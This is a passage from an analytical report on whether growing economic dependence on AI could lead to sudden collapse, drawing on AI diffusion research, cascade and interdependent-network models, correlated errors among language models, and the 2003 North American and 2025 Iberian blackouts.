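Comparisons with electricity can mislead, though, because the two sets of figures measure different things. Devine's figures are shares of all the power capacity that drove machines. The equivalent for AI would be the share of all work done with AI. Narayanan estimated this at 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours in slides for the World Bank titled *AI as Normal Technology*, at a time when about 40% of American adults used generative AI. By that measure, AI in 2025 was roughly where electric drive had been in 1899. Use has grown since, so the share is probably higher now.

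None of this measures dependence, because a firm counts as a user even if it could easily do without AI. The Census Bureau has added questions on which business functions use AI, on training and changes to workflow, and on why some firms don't use it, but it doesn't mention a question about whether a firm could carry on without AI. The most direct evidence so far comes from the Korean volunteers and the Italian ban on ChatGPT. In both cases, work got slower or worse but mostly continued.

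Even if AI were used for only a small share of working hours, that would be weak evidence that firms could cope without it. Electricity was at most about 3% of a factory's costs, but a factory that had an electric motor on each machine and no generator of its own stopped completely without power.

The figures by industry are more reassuring. In May 2026 about 40% of firms in the information sector and 34% in finance and insurance used AI, compared with about 14% in retail. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on the same national survey, finds that agriculture, transport and construction lag behind. So some of the most essential industries were among the slowest to adopt AI. But a farmer who has never used AI may still rely on a bank or a supplier that does, and the survey doesn't measure that indirect dependence.

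Employment data may also show whether firms are giving up their fallback, which for AI is often a person who can do the work unaided. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* cites a 2025 study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Revelio Labs, a company that tracks jobs data, put the gap at 20% by August 2026. If firms hire fewer beginners, fewer people will learn to do these jobs without AI. But Revelio also found that firms using AI were adding staff faster than other firms, and a Danish study ruled out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% two years after adoption. The evidence is too mixed to show that firms are dismissing the people they would need if AI failed.

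Firms might give up their old way of working sooner than factory owners gave up steam, for two reasons. An idle steam engine costs little beyond the space it takes up, whereas a spare employee costs a salary every month. Most firms also rent AI from companies that run it in distant data centres, so they rely on an outside supplier from the first day. American factories took more than 30 years to become that reliant on outside suppliers of electricity. A firm can avoid relying on an AI supplier by running a freely available model on its own computers, if it has the equipment and the staff.

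Many functions use AI, but there is only weak evidence that vital ones already depend on it, mainly because hardly anyone has tried to measure that dependence.

### The argument that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They divide AI's progress into four stages: researchers develop a method, such as the language model; companies turn it into products; people start to use the products; and finally organisations and laws change to make full use of them. Different things limit the speed of each stage. A product has to be reliable as well as capable, people need time to learn it, and an organisation may have to rearrange its work, much as factories did for electric motors.

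*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, argues that deployment differs from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new capability overnight, but they may make little use of it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% in a year.

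They are especially critical of a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, which is too short a time for anyone to reorganise their work. They also point out that the figure had apparently only doubled a year later. That point is weaker now, since ChatGPT then went from about 200 million weekly users to 800 million in little more than a year. But their main objection still holds, because even 800 million users might be using it for things they could easily do another way.

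AI doesn't have to wait for new wires to be laid, as electricity did. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that 80% of students at an elite American college had adopted AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. It attributes this partly to the service being free and usable on devices students already had. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that access is now almost instant, but they think this removes only one obstacle among many. In their view, it has made diffusion slightly faster, though it feels dramatically faster because people constantly have to decide whether to use AI.

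"Slightly" seems too low if electricity is the model. Power stations, wires, incompatible currents and durable old machinery caused much of electricity's delay, and AI users mostly face no similar obstacles, since they can start with a subscription and keep their building. But they may still have to reorganise work, which was slow with electricity. Engineers were recommending separate motors for groups of machines in 1891, but unit drive became the usual method only in the 1920s. It is therefore reasonable to expect AI to take less time than electricity did but more than the user numbers suggest, which leaves a wide range. In a longer version of his paper on the dynamo, David (1989) warned that the analogy with computers has many limits if taken literally.

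A more radical reply, described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), is that highly capable AI systems would adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many obstacles lie outside the technology. A better AI system doesn't remove a licensing law or the need for a dozen agencies to agree before anything changes. They point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the costs are well known. They admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

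*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. This seems logically right, since historians looking only at the first 15 years of electric drive could have called it a disappointment.

### Does slow spread mean slow failure?

Even if AI spreads over decades, a failure may not be slow enough to manage. *Why AI Could Cause an Economic Collapse*, a newsletter article from TheWhiteBox, claims that earlier technologies spread slowly enough for young people to retrain and older people to retire, and raises the concern that AI won't. Slow adoption does help with jobs, because workers have years to find new ones when the old ones disappear gradually. But it doesn't affect how long people have to respond when a service they rely on stops.

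Investment, training, law and habit determine how fast a technology spreads, but how fast it fails depends on how its parts are connected, whether they share a weak point, and how long its users can manage with what they have in stock. Electric motors took 45 years to reach 78% of the capacity driving machinery in American factories. They still stop almost immediately when the current does, and slower adoption would not have kept them running any longer.

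Slow spread can make a failure worse. When a technology spreads quickly, the old method is often still available, which is why the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 after three days did so little damage. Over several decades, the people who know the old method retire and the companies that supplied it close. Suppose 20% of firms use AI and 5% of those have lost their fallback. Then 1% of all firms depend on AI. If use later rises to 80% and half of those firms have lost their fallback, 40% of all firms depend on it. Use has quadrupled, but dependence is 40 times as high. This change could take five years or fifty, and in either case it would be hard to detect from adoption figures.

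Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, but they don't conclude that it would fail slowly. They advise governments to build resilience, partly because they think nobody can predict how AI will affect society. Narayanan argues that nonproliferation, the policy of restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, would make shocks "much more sudden when they do occur". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay by the pair, calls the policy brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. This argument is about misuse of AI, but it treats suddenness as a result of how people arrange their defences, and it would apply even if AI spread slowly.

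Adoption can also reverse. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which innovations go through chaotic booms and busts as they spread across networks. A bust of this kind could ruin AI companies, but it would be much less dangerous for their customers if those customers had left for something they liked better.

Slow spread offers some protection while it lasts, because old methods remain in use alongside new ones. In 1919, nearly half of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories was still not electric, and factories generated their own power for 43% of their electric motors. Even if every utility had failed on the same day, about 70% of this capacity could have kept running. By 1929, electric motors made up 78% of the capacity, and utilities had become the main source of their power.

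## How one failure becomes many

Something is always broken in a large economy. A failure can lead to a collapse only if it spreads to other systems or shares a cause with other failures, and people can't stop it in time. The second and third premises of the case for sudden collapse are that this can happen. Engineers, physicists and sociologists have studied the same problem for decades, mostly without AI in mind.

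If a system needs all fifty of its parts, and each part has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, the system's chance of failing that month is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> by Manheim's formula, or a little over 39%. With five parts, the chance would be about 5%.

If each of the fifty parts had an equally reliable and independent backup, the chance would drop from 39% to about 0.5%.

The formula shows why long chains of suppliers are unreliable, but it doesn't explain a rare, sudden collapse of many systems together. In it, each failure is independent of the others. It also describes frequent breakdowns, and the owners of a system that broke down in two months out of five would soon redesign it.

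### Cascades and spare capacity

If ten identical units, such as power lines or data centres, share a load equally, the failure of a few can overload the rest. Suppose each can carry 100 and carries 80. If two units fail, the remaining eight carry 100 each, which is their limit. A third failure would put about 114 on each of the other seven, and all of them would fail. If each unit carries 95 at the start, a single failure is enough to make the rest fail, because the other nine would have to carry almost 106 each.

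If n units of capacity C each carry a load L, the group can survive k failures only if nL/(n − k) is no more than C. Suppose ten units of capacity 100 each carry a load of 80, and the load grows by 2% a year while nobody adds capacity. After one year each unit carries 81.6, and the group can survive only one failure instead of two. After six years each carries 90.1, and a single failure would overload the rest and suddenly bring down the whole group. No customer would notice the spare capacity shrinking over those six years, and the accounts would probably look better, since the same equipment would be serving more people.

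When the third unit fails, the operator can still prevent a total outage by cutting the load from 800 to 700, so that each of the seven remaining units carries 100. An eighth of the customers would lose service instead of all of them. An AI company can reduce its load in the same way by refusing or delaying some requests. But this works only if a person or an automatic device reacts before the next unit fails.

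### Networks that depend on each other

A power station needs computers to control it, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues modelled this mutual dependence between two networks in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009, published in *Nature* in 2010). Each node in network A depends on one node in network B, and vice versa. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network.

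The cascade starts when some nodes in A fail at random, which makes their partners in B fail too. This breaks B into pieces. Nodes in B that lose contact with the main cluster stop working, so their partners in A stop too, which breaks up A further. The process continues until no more nodes fail.

Let a be the average number of links per node, p the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, and P the share still working at the end. For randomly linked networks with the same a, the equations reduce to

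single network: P = p(1 − e<sup>−aP</sup>)

coupled pair: P = p(1 − e<sup>−aP</sup>)<sup>2</sup>.

The term in brackets is the chance that a node has a link to the working cluster. A node in the coupled pair needs such a link in both networks, so the term is squared.

The square makes the breakdown abrupt. When P is small, the chance of having a link is roughly aP, so as p falls, the working cluster of a single network shrinks smoothly and disappears at p = 1/a. In the coupled pair, the chance is roughly (aP)<sup>2</sup>, which is much smaller, so a small cluster can't hold itself together. The working share therefore drops straight from a substantial value to zero. Buldyrev and colleagues calculate that this happens at p = 2.4554/a, when a share of 1.2564/a is still working.

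With four links per node, a single network can lose up to 75% of its nodes before the main cluster disappears. The coupled pair can lose only about 39%, and about 31% of its nodes are still working just before the end. Solving the equations for several sizes of shock gives:

| Nodes lost at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
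| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

After a 20% loss, the coupled pair looks almost as healthy as the single network. An engineer who had seen it survive several shocks of that size would have little reason to expect a 40% loss to destroy it.

"Abrupt" here means that a slightly larger shock does far more damage, not that the collapse is fast. The model runs in rounds of failure with no set length, and a shock just past the threshold takes many rounds to bring the networks down. After a 40% loss, the working share falls to 53%, 43%, 39% and 36% in the first four rounds, then continues to fall much further. People could step in if each round took a day, but not if each took a second. The model therefore supports the premise that systems can fail together, but it doesn't show whether they would fail too fast for anyone to respond.

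Buldyrev and colleagues also studied hubs, which have far more links than other nodes. They found that, for a given average number of links per node, hubs help a single network survive random failures but make a coupled pair of networks more vulnerable to them. This is partly because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

The model is very simplified. It assumes that every node depends completely on its partner, that fragments outside the main cluster stop working, and that nobody repairs anything. Later research relaxes some of these assumptions. *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) cites a follow-up by Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, who found that sufficiently weak coupling makes the breakdown continuous again. This makes sense, since a node with its own supply needs only one link to the working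 cluster. *Cascading failures in interdependent networks with finite functional components* (2016) allows small fragments to keep working, as a hospital with its own generator would. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Networks with Multiple Supply-Demand Links and Functionality Thresholds* (2017) gives each node several suppliers, but it also cites work that found coupled networks extremely vulnerable when their links follow geography.

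For AI, the most doubtful assumption is that the dependence runs both ways. Data centres need the power grid, but there is little evidence that grids already need AI to run. As long as grids can run without AI, a blackout that shuts down data centres won't get worse as a result. The dependence would become mutual if grid operators handed control to AI systems and gave up their conventional software.

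### Perrow's normal accidents

These models assume that someone could draw a diagram of the system. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that the operators of some systems can't understand a failure while it is happening, because those systems combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators can't easily see. Tight coupling means there is little slack, so one step quickly follows another and people can't pause the process or substitute something else.

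A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so its operators can usually see what is wrong, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so most of its mistakes don't need to be fixed immediately. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open while a light indicated that it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, which made the accident much worse. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he thought the design of the system made them inevitable, even if they were rare. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

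A firm can tighten the coupling by letting AI act without approval. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) define expected loss as the product of the chance of a failure, the chance that it does harm before anyone stops it, and the average damage when it does. Suppose an AI system gets 1% of its decisions wrong. If staff review every decision and catch 95% of the errors, 0.05% of decisions do harm. If the system acts at once and staff catch only 10% of the errors in time, 0.9% do harm, which is eighteen times as many even though the AI is just as accurate. Srivastava and Sah haven't yet tested their framework on data, and they assume that automation doesn't change how often the system fails. But the example shows how an organisation could make the third premise true just by removing a review step.

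The best-known reply to Perrow came from researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who studied "high-reliability organisations" from the 1980s onwards. They pointed out that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and tightly coupled but have very few serious accidents. Their staff train constantly and report small errors before they grow. In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem can take charge, whatever their rank.

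Neither side can easily prove the other wrong. Perrow also expected accidents to be rare, so a long safe record is compatible with his theory. The Berkeley research is a good reason to think that a power company or an AI developer could run a dangerous system safely if it tried hard enough. It is less reassuring about a whole economy, because one organisation commands everyone on an aircraft carrier, whereas nobody is in charge of all the firms that a shared AI failure would affect. High reliability also requires people who know the work intimately, and firms may lose those people when they automate.

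### Failures with a common cause

A cascade takes time to spread, so somebody may be able to interrupt it, whereas a common-mode failure can hit every system at once.

Suppose a firm can buy the same service from ten suppliers, each of which is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten are down together with probability 0.01<sup>10</sup>, or practically never. Now suppose they all rely on one component that is down with probability π = 0.1%, and that each supplier is otherwise down independently with probability α = 0.9%. The probability that all m suppliers are down together is then π + (1 − π)α<sup>m</sup>, which is about 0.1% for ten suppliers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses this formula for AI models that make mistakes together.

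| Number of suppliers | All down per year if independent | All down per year if they share the component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 hours | 88 hours |
| 2 | 53 minutes | 9.5 hours |
| 3 | 32 seconds | 8.8 hours |
| 10 | less than a trillionth of a second | 8.8 hours |

A second supplier is well worth having whether or not the suppliers share a component. If they do share one, adding more suppliers after that is almost useless. A customer couldn't tell whether they share one by checking their individual records, because each supplier is down for 88 hours a year either way.

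Firms often don't know when their suppliers depend on the same source. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers that had tried to reduce their supply risks discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut down. Manheim, who describes the case, also cites research in which 12% to 13% of firms' direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers further up the chain.

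Systems can have the same flaw even if they don't share any parts. Manheim's example is Spectre, a family of security vulnerabilities in computer processors. To save time, many processors guess which instructions will come next and start on them early. This technique caused the vulnerabilities, so every processor that used it had closely related flaws. Models from competing AI companies could also share flaws, because the companies train them in similar ways on much of the same text.

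Common-mode failures can be easier to recover from than cascades, because a single repair may restore everything. If a shared component fails and engineers can replace it in an hour, everyone may lose service, but only briefly. A cascade may leave damage in many places, and each may need its own repair.

### Monoculture

One disease can destroy a whole field planted with a single variety of crop. Computer security researchers had long applied this comparison to software before 2021, when *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) gave the argument about decision-making algorithms its standard form. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that monoculture can make decisions worse even if nothing unusual happens. Most people had assumed that it improved decisions in normal times but risked disaster when conditions changed.

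In one model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the best applicant left on its list. A committee hiring two people faces a similar choice. It can take the top two names from one list, or hire the first and rank the others again the next day. Under the model's assumptions about errors, the new ranking gives a better second hire on average. Two firms that share an algorithm lose this benefit because the second firm to hire uses the same ranking as the first.

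Kleinberg and Raghavan consider two firms that can each hire using their own recruiters or the same algorithm. They prove that, however good the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would rationally choose whatever the other did, even though both would do better if neither used it. This isn't true of every algorithm, since a nearly perfect one would help both firms because they would share few mistakes.

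The harm may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much a similar hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But the result covers the average quality of decisions in normal times. These hiring models don't include a shock, which is what people who fear collapse are worried about.

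### How often language models make the same mistake

Firms that use different models would be less likely to fail together if the models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will agree on right answers. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

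Even unrelated models may pick the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, shared failure was still above chance, at about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Kim and colleagues used a different measure, so the results aren't directly comparable, but tempting answers probably explain much of the raw agreement.

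Forecasts show a stronger pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. It cites earlier research that typically put the figure for human forecasters between 0.1 and 0.3, though those people answered different questions.

A standard formula converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent models. N models whose errors correlate at r are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. At 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591 between different small models making rough numerical estimates. Thirty answers from different models were therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth less than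 1.7.

Some models fail separately. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks had a correlation of only 0.12, while the average correlation within a cluster of eight other models was 0.90. But in the forecasting study, the correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74. Two models may therefore be good backups for each other in one job and poor ones in another, and a firm can't tell which without testing them on its own work.

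Even a full set of pairwise correlations may not show how often all the models fail at once. Suppose each of three models fails on half of all questions, and any two of them fail together on a quarter. With those same pairwise figures, all three might fail together on an eighth of the questions, on a quarter of them, or never. Chen therefore counted the joint failures directly, and found that all 67 models, from 21 companies and other providers, got the same 5.2% of problems wrong in a mathematics set. The best estimate from pairwise correlations was about 2%.

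The format of the question made a large difference. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the science questions, all the models he tested failed on the same 12.7% of them. Work in a real firm rarely comes with a list of options, so the higher figure is probably more relevant. However, these percentages come from only 17 questions in mathematics and 10 in science. The answer key may also be wrong in places. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models answered "incorrectly", and traced some of the agreement between models to flaws in the test.

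These results are good evidence that consulting several AI models is a poor substitute for getting independent judgements, but much weaker evidence that AI services would fail at the same time. If two models get the same law question wrong, their errors do combined harm only if users of both ask that question and act on the answers at about the same time. This could happen if a war or a pandemic suddenly gave many AI systems the same unfamiliar problem. Otherwise the errors would be spread out over time, and the damage would probably build up gradually.

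A simulation by Kim and colleagues illustrates how shared judgements could add up. Twenty firms were hiring for the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants that a randomly chosen language model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen independently at random, the figure would have been 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or 0.3%. Some of the applicants who got no interview were presumably unsuitable, so not all of this agreement was error. But if the models misjudged an applicant, the other firms might not catch the mistake.

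### What would keep AI failures independent

A firm would need to trace its suppliers' suppliers to find out whether its AI suppliers share a data centre, cloud company or network. The carmakers had failed to do this. Firms could also install updates at different times, so that a faulty update would show up at a few firms before it reached the rest.

It is harder to protect against shared errors, because one can tell little about a model's mistakes from its brand. Tieman and Markou borrow the idea from ecology that a backup is useful only if it responds differently to the same disturbance. They compressed the models' answers to open-ended questions to measure how much each pair shared patterns of wording and structure. By their corrected measure, the least similar pairs had about half as much shared failure as the most similar pairs. How much the answers differed in meaning was almost unrelated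 to shared failure. Even the least similar pairs failed together more often than expected by chance, and nobody has yet shown that choosing models this way makes a working system more reliable.

Variety can reduce shared failures even among one company's models. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well AI models understand their teammates in the cooperative card game Hanabi. In one comparison, four different Claude models all misread a teammate at once 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for copies of a single model, even though the models in the mixed group were individually less accurate.

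Asking several models to vote is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct models were sometimes outvoted. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI agents working together may also reinforce one another's errors. A supervisor can mistake a shared error for confirmation. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* therefore recommends treating unanimous agreement on an unclear question as a possible warning sign, and checking AI with different methods, such as human review and fixed rules.

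Firms have little incentive to diversify their models on their own. Each wants the most accurate model, so many will choose the same one. If Kim and colleagues are right, even firms that choose different models will get ones that increasingly make the same errors. Variety can also reduce accuracy. When Chen combined models of unequal quality by simple majority vote, the result was usually worse than the best model alone. Mixing models of similar quality did about 2.7 percentage points better on average than asking one model repeatedly.

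However, a fallback can be worse than the system it replaces, as long as it works when that system fails. A bad model update won't affect a bank's old rules engine, and neither will an outage at an AI company if the bank runs the engine on its own computers.

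## What blackouts and oil shocks show about sudden failure

Power grids are the best-recorded case of sudden failure in something people can't easily do without. After a large blackout, investigators collect measurements from power stations, lines and control rooms, and can often work out what happened second by second. Oil supplies have also failed on a large scale, but much more slowly. People who fear a sudden AI crash usually have something like a blackout in mind, so it matters whether AI is more like electricity or oil.

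### The North American blackout of August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 built up over hours before spreading within minutes. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces it to FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. At 13:31 one of FirstEnergy's large generators, Eastlake 5, stopped. Two others nearby were already unavailable, so the company had to bring in more power over long lines. By 15:00 it was importing 21% of the power its customers used.

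A well-run grid can survive the loss of any single line or generator. FirstEnergy's part of the grid lost this margin at 15:05, when a major line failed. In the task force's simulations, it would have kept the margin if Eastlake 5 had still been running. But FirstEnergy didn't check what a further failure would do, and its operators didn't know that the line had failed.

The operators didn't know because their alarm software had stopped working at about 14:14. It stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it. The main alarm computer failed at 14:41. A backup took over the same programs and failed 13 minutes later. The company's computer staff received automatic messages about the failed machines and were trying to fix them, but for over an hour nobody in the control room realised anything was wrong. When other companies rang to report trouble on FirstEnergy's lines,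 the operators checked their out-of-date information and discounted the calls.

The regional coordinator, MISO, was supposed to provide a second check on the grid. Its own software for estimating the state of the grid had produced a bad result at 12:15. An analyst switched off the automatic runs to find the fault, fixed it, then went to lunch, forgetting to switch them back on. MISO's tools were not fully working again until 16:04, about two minutes before the main cascade.

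In the hour after 15:05, FirstEnergy lost three major lines, and from 15:39 the smaller lines around them started to fail under the extra load. Another major line, Sammis–Star, disconnected at 16:05:57, and the failure spread into Michigan and beyond. At 16:10:45 the north-east separated from the rest of the eastern grid, and by 16:12 it had itself split into areas with no connection to one another.

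People had more than two and a half hours to act after Eastlake 5 stopped, and then about six minutes in which they could do almost nothing. The task force concluded that they could have prevented the blackout. Its simulations suggested that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time might have been enough, which is 2.4% of the 61,800 MW that customers eventually lost. FirstEnergy's operators saw no reason to cut anyone off because they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was working normally. A firm that relies on AI to detect problems could make the same mistake if the AI stopped detecting them.

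### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in about half a minute because the voltage was too high, which had never before caused a major European blackout. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) and its earlier chronology, ENTSO-E (2025), give this sequence, in Spanish time:

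| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:07 and 12:19–12:21 | Power and frequency swing back and forth. Spanish and French operators calm the swings, but their measures raise the voltage |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer in Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 MW of wind and solar power |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
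| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The Iberian grid collapses completely |

According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the cascade began at 12:32, when smaller plants started to disconnect, and lasted about 90 seconds.

Voltage tends to rise on lines that carry little power. Grid operators hold it down with equipment that absorbs reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing any work. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed an amount that depended on their own output, regardless of the voltage. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and more plants disconnected to protect themselves. Some conventional power stations were also absorbing less than they should have.

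Operators could also absorb reactive power with shunt reactors, but had to connect them by hand. They had disconnected some during the swings, when the voltage was temporarily low. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and operators had no time to connect the rest.

The grid's last automatic defence also failed. When frequency falls, relays cut off blocks of customers to bring demand back down to supply. The relays did this in both countries, but they could not stop a failure caused by high voltage, and cutting off customers leaves the lines even more lightly loaded. Spain was not short of power when the trouble began. By 12:33:18 it had lost about 2,500 MW, according to Gouverneur (2025) in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, which was less than the 3,800 MW it was scheduled to export.

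Some protective equipment disconnected plants unnecessarily. According to Gouverneur's slides, the voltage on the transmission side of the Granada transformer was 417.9 kilovolts when the transformer disconnected, well below Spain's limit of 435. Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections broke the applicable rules. This supports Perrow's warning that safety devices can become part of an accident, though better settings would have helped a great deal in this case.

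Grid operators had much less warning before the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal than FirstEnergy's operators had in 2003. Calculations on the morning of the blackout showed that the grid could survive any single failure. The voltage swings beforehand didn't count as violations on the official European scale for grid incidents. The scale counts only episodes longer than 30 seconds, and voltage in Spain was more than 10% too high for 16 seconds before the grid collapsed, according to an excerpt from the final report in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

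The underlying weakness was much older. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), an analysis by the British energy research centre UKERC, notes that Spain's grid operator had already identified the lack of voltage control from renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules. The plants could have controlled voltage, but nobody required them to. UKERC rejects the popular explanation that Spain simply had too much renewable energy.

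The two blackouts compare as follows. The cost for Spain is an estimate by the country's main employers' association.

| | North America, 2003 | Spain and Portugal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main cascade | About 6 minutes | About half a minute |
| People affected | About 50 million | Nearly 60 million |
| Demand lost | 61,800 MW | 31,538 MW |
| Time to restore | Up to 4 days in parts of the US, and over a week of rolling cuts in parts of Ontario | About 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain |
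| Deaths | About 90 more than expected in New York City | Eight reported, and an estimated 167 more than expected in Spain |
| Cost | $4–10 billion in the US | About €1.6 billion in Spain |

The death tolls are uncertain. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, compared deaths in 2025 with what a statistical model predicted from earlier years. They estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. Most were women over 84. Over the whole week the excess was no longer clear, perhaps because some very frail people died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. Portugal had no clear excess. An earlier estimate for Spain by García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula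 power outage*, was similar at 147 deaths, but its range included zero.

Four of the eight officially reported deaths came from the ways people coped, such as running generators indoors or lighting candles. Improvised fallbacks can therefore be dangerous.

These blackouts were outages rather than collapses. Canada's output fell by 0.7% in August 2003, which is about 0.06% of a year's output if the loss was confined to that month. The blackouts are strong evidence that a vital service can fail for tens of millions of people faster than anyone can respond. They are also evidence that engineers can usually restore it before most people run out of food or water.

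### Restarting a grid from nothing

Most power stations need electricity before they can produce any. They use it to run pumps, fans and control systems, and normally take it from the grid. A station with black-start capability can start without the grid, usually because it has a battery or a small diesel generator. Hydroelectric stations are well suited to this because it takes little power to let water into a turbine.

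After a total blackout, operators start a station that doesn't need outside power, connect it to a line, and use the line to start other stations. They reconnect customers in small blocks, because a sudden large load could lower the frequency and cause another blackout. The result is a small working grid, called an island, which they enlarge and eventually join to others once their frequencies match.

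Spain restored its grid with help from its neighbours. ENTSO-E's chronology shows that operators re-energised a line from France at 12:44, 11 minutes after the collapse, and one from Morocco at 13:04. Within the first hour, several hydroelectric stations began black-start procedures, which restart a plant without power from the grid. Power Peak Digest reports that eight islands, or separately running sections of the grid, were working by 15:30. The Spanish transmission grid was fully restored at around 04:00 the next morning.

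Portugal borders only Spain, so at first it had no neighbour to draw power from. Its two black-start stations failed on their first attempts. One succeeded at 16:11, more than three and a half hours after the blackout began, and the other at 17:26. Restoration sped up after 18:36, when a line from Spain came back. If the blackout had covered all of Europe, neither country could have drawn power from a neighbour. The expert panel now wants mandatory black-start tests every three years, according to Digital Substation.

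Texas came close to needing a black start in February 2021, under much worse conditions. Extreme cold froze equipment and disrupted the supply of natural gas. For over two days, an average of 34,000 MW of generating capacity was unavailable, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), the report of an inquiry led by FERC, the US energy regulator. This was nearly half of the state grid's highest winter demand that year. The Zweig List, an engineering publication, reports that the grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. After nine minutes below that level, relays would have started to disconnect more power stations.

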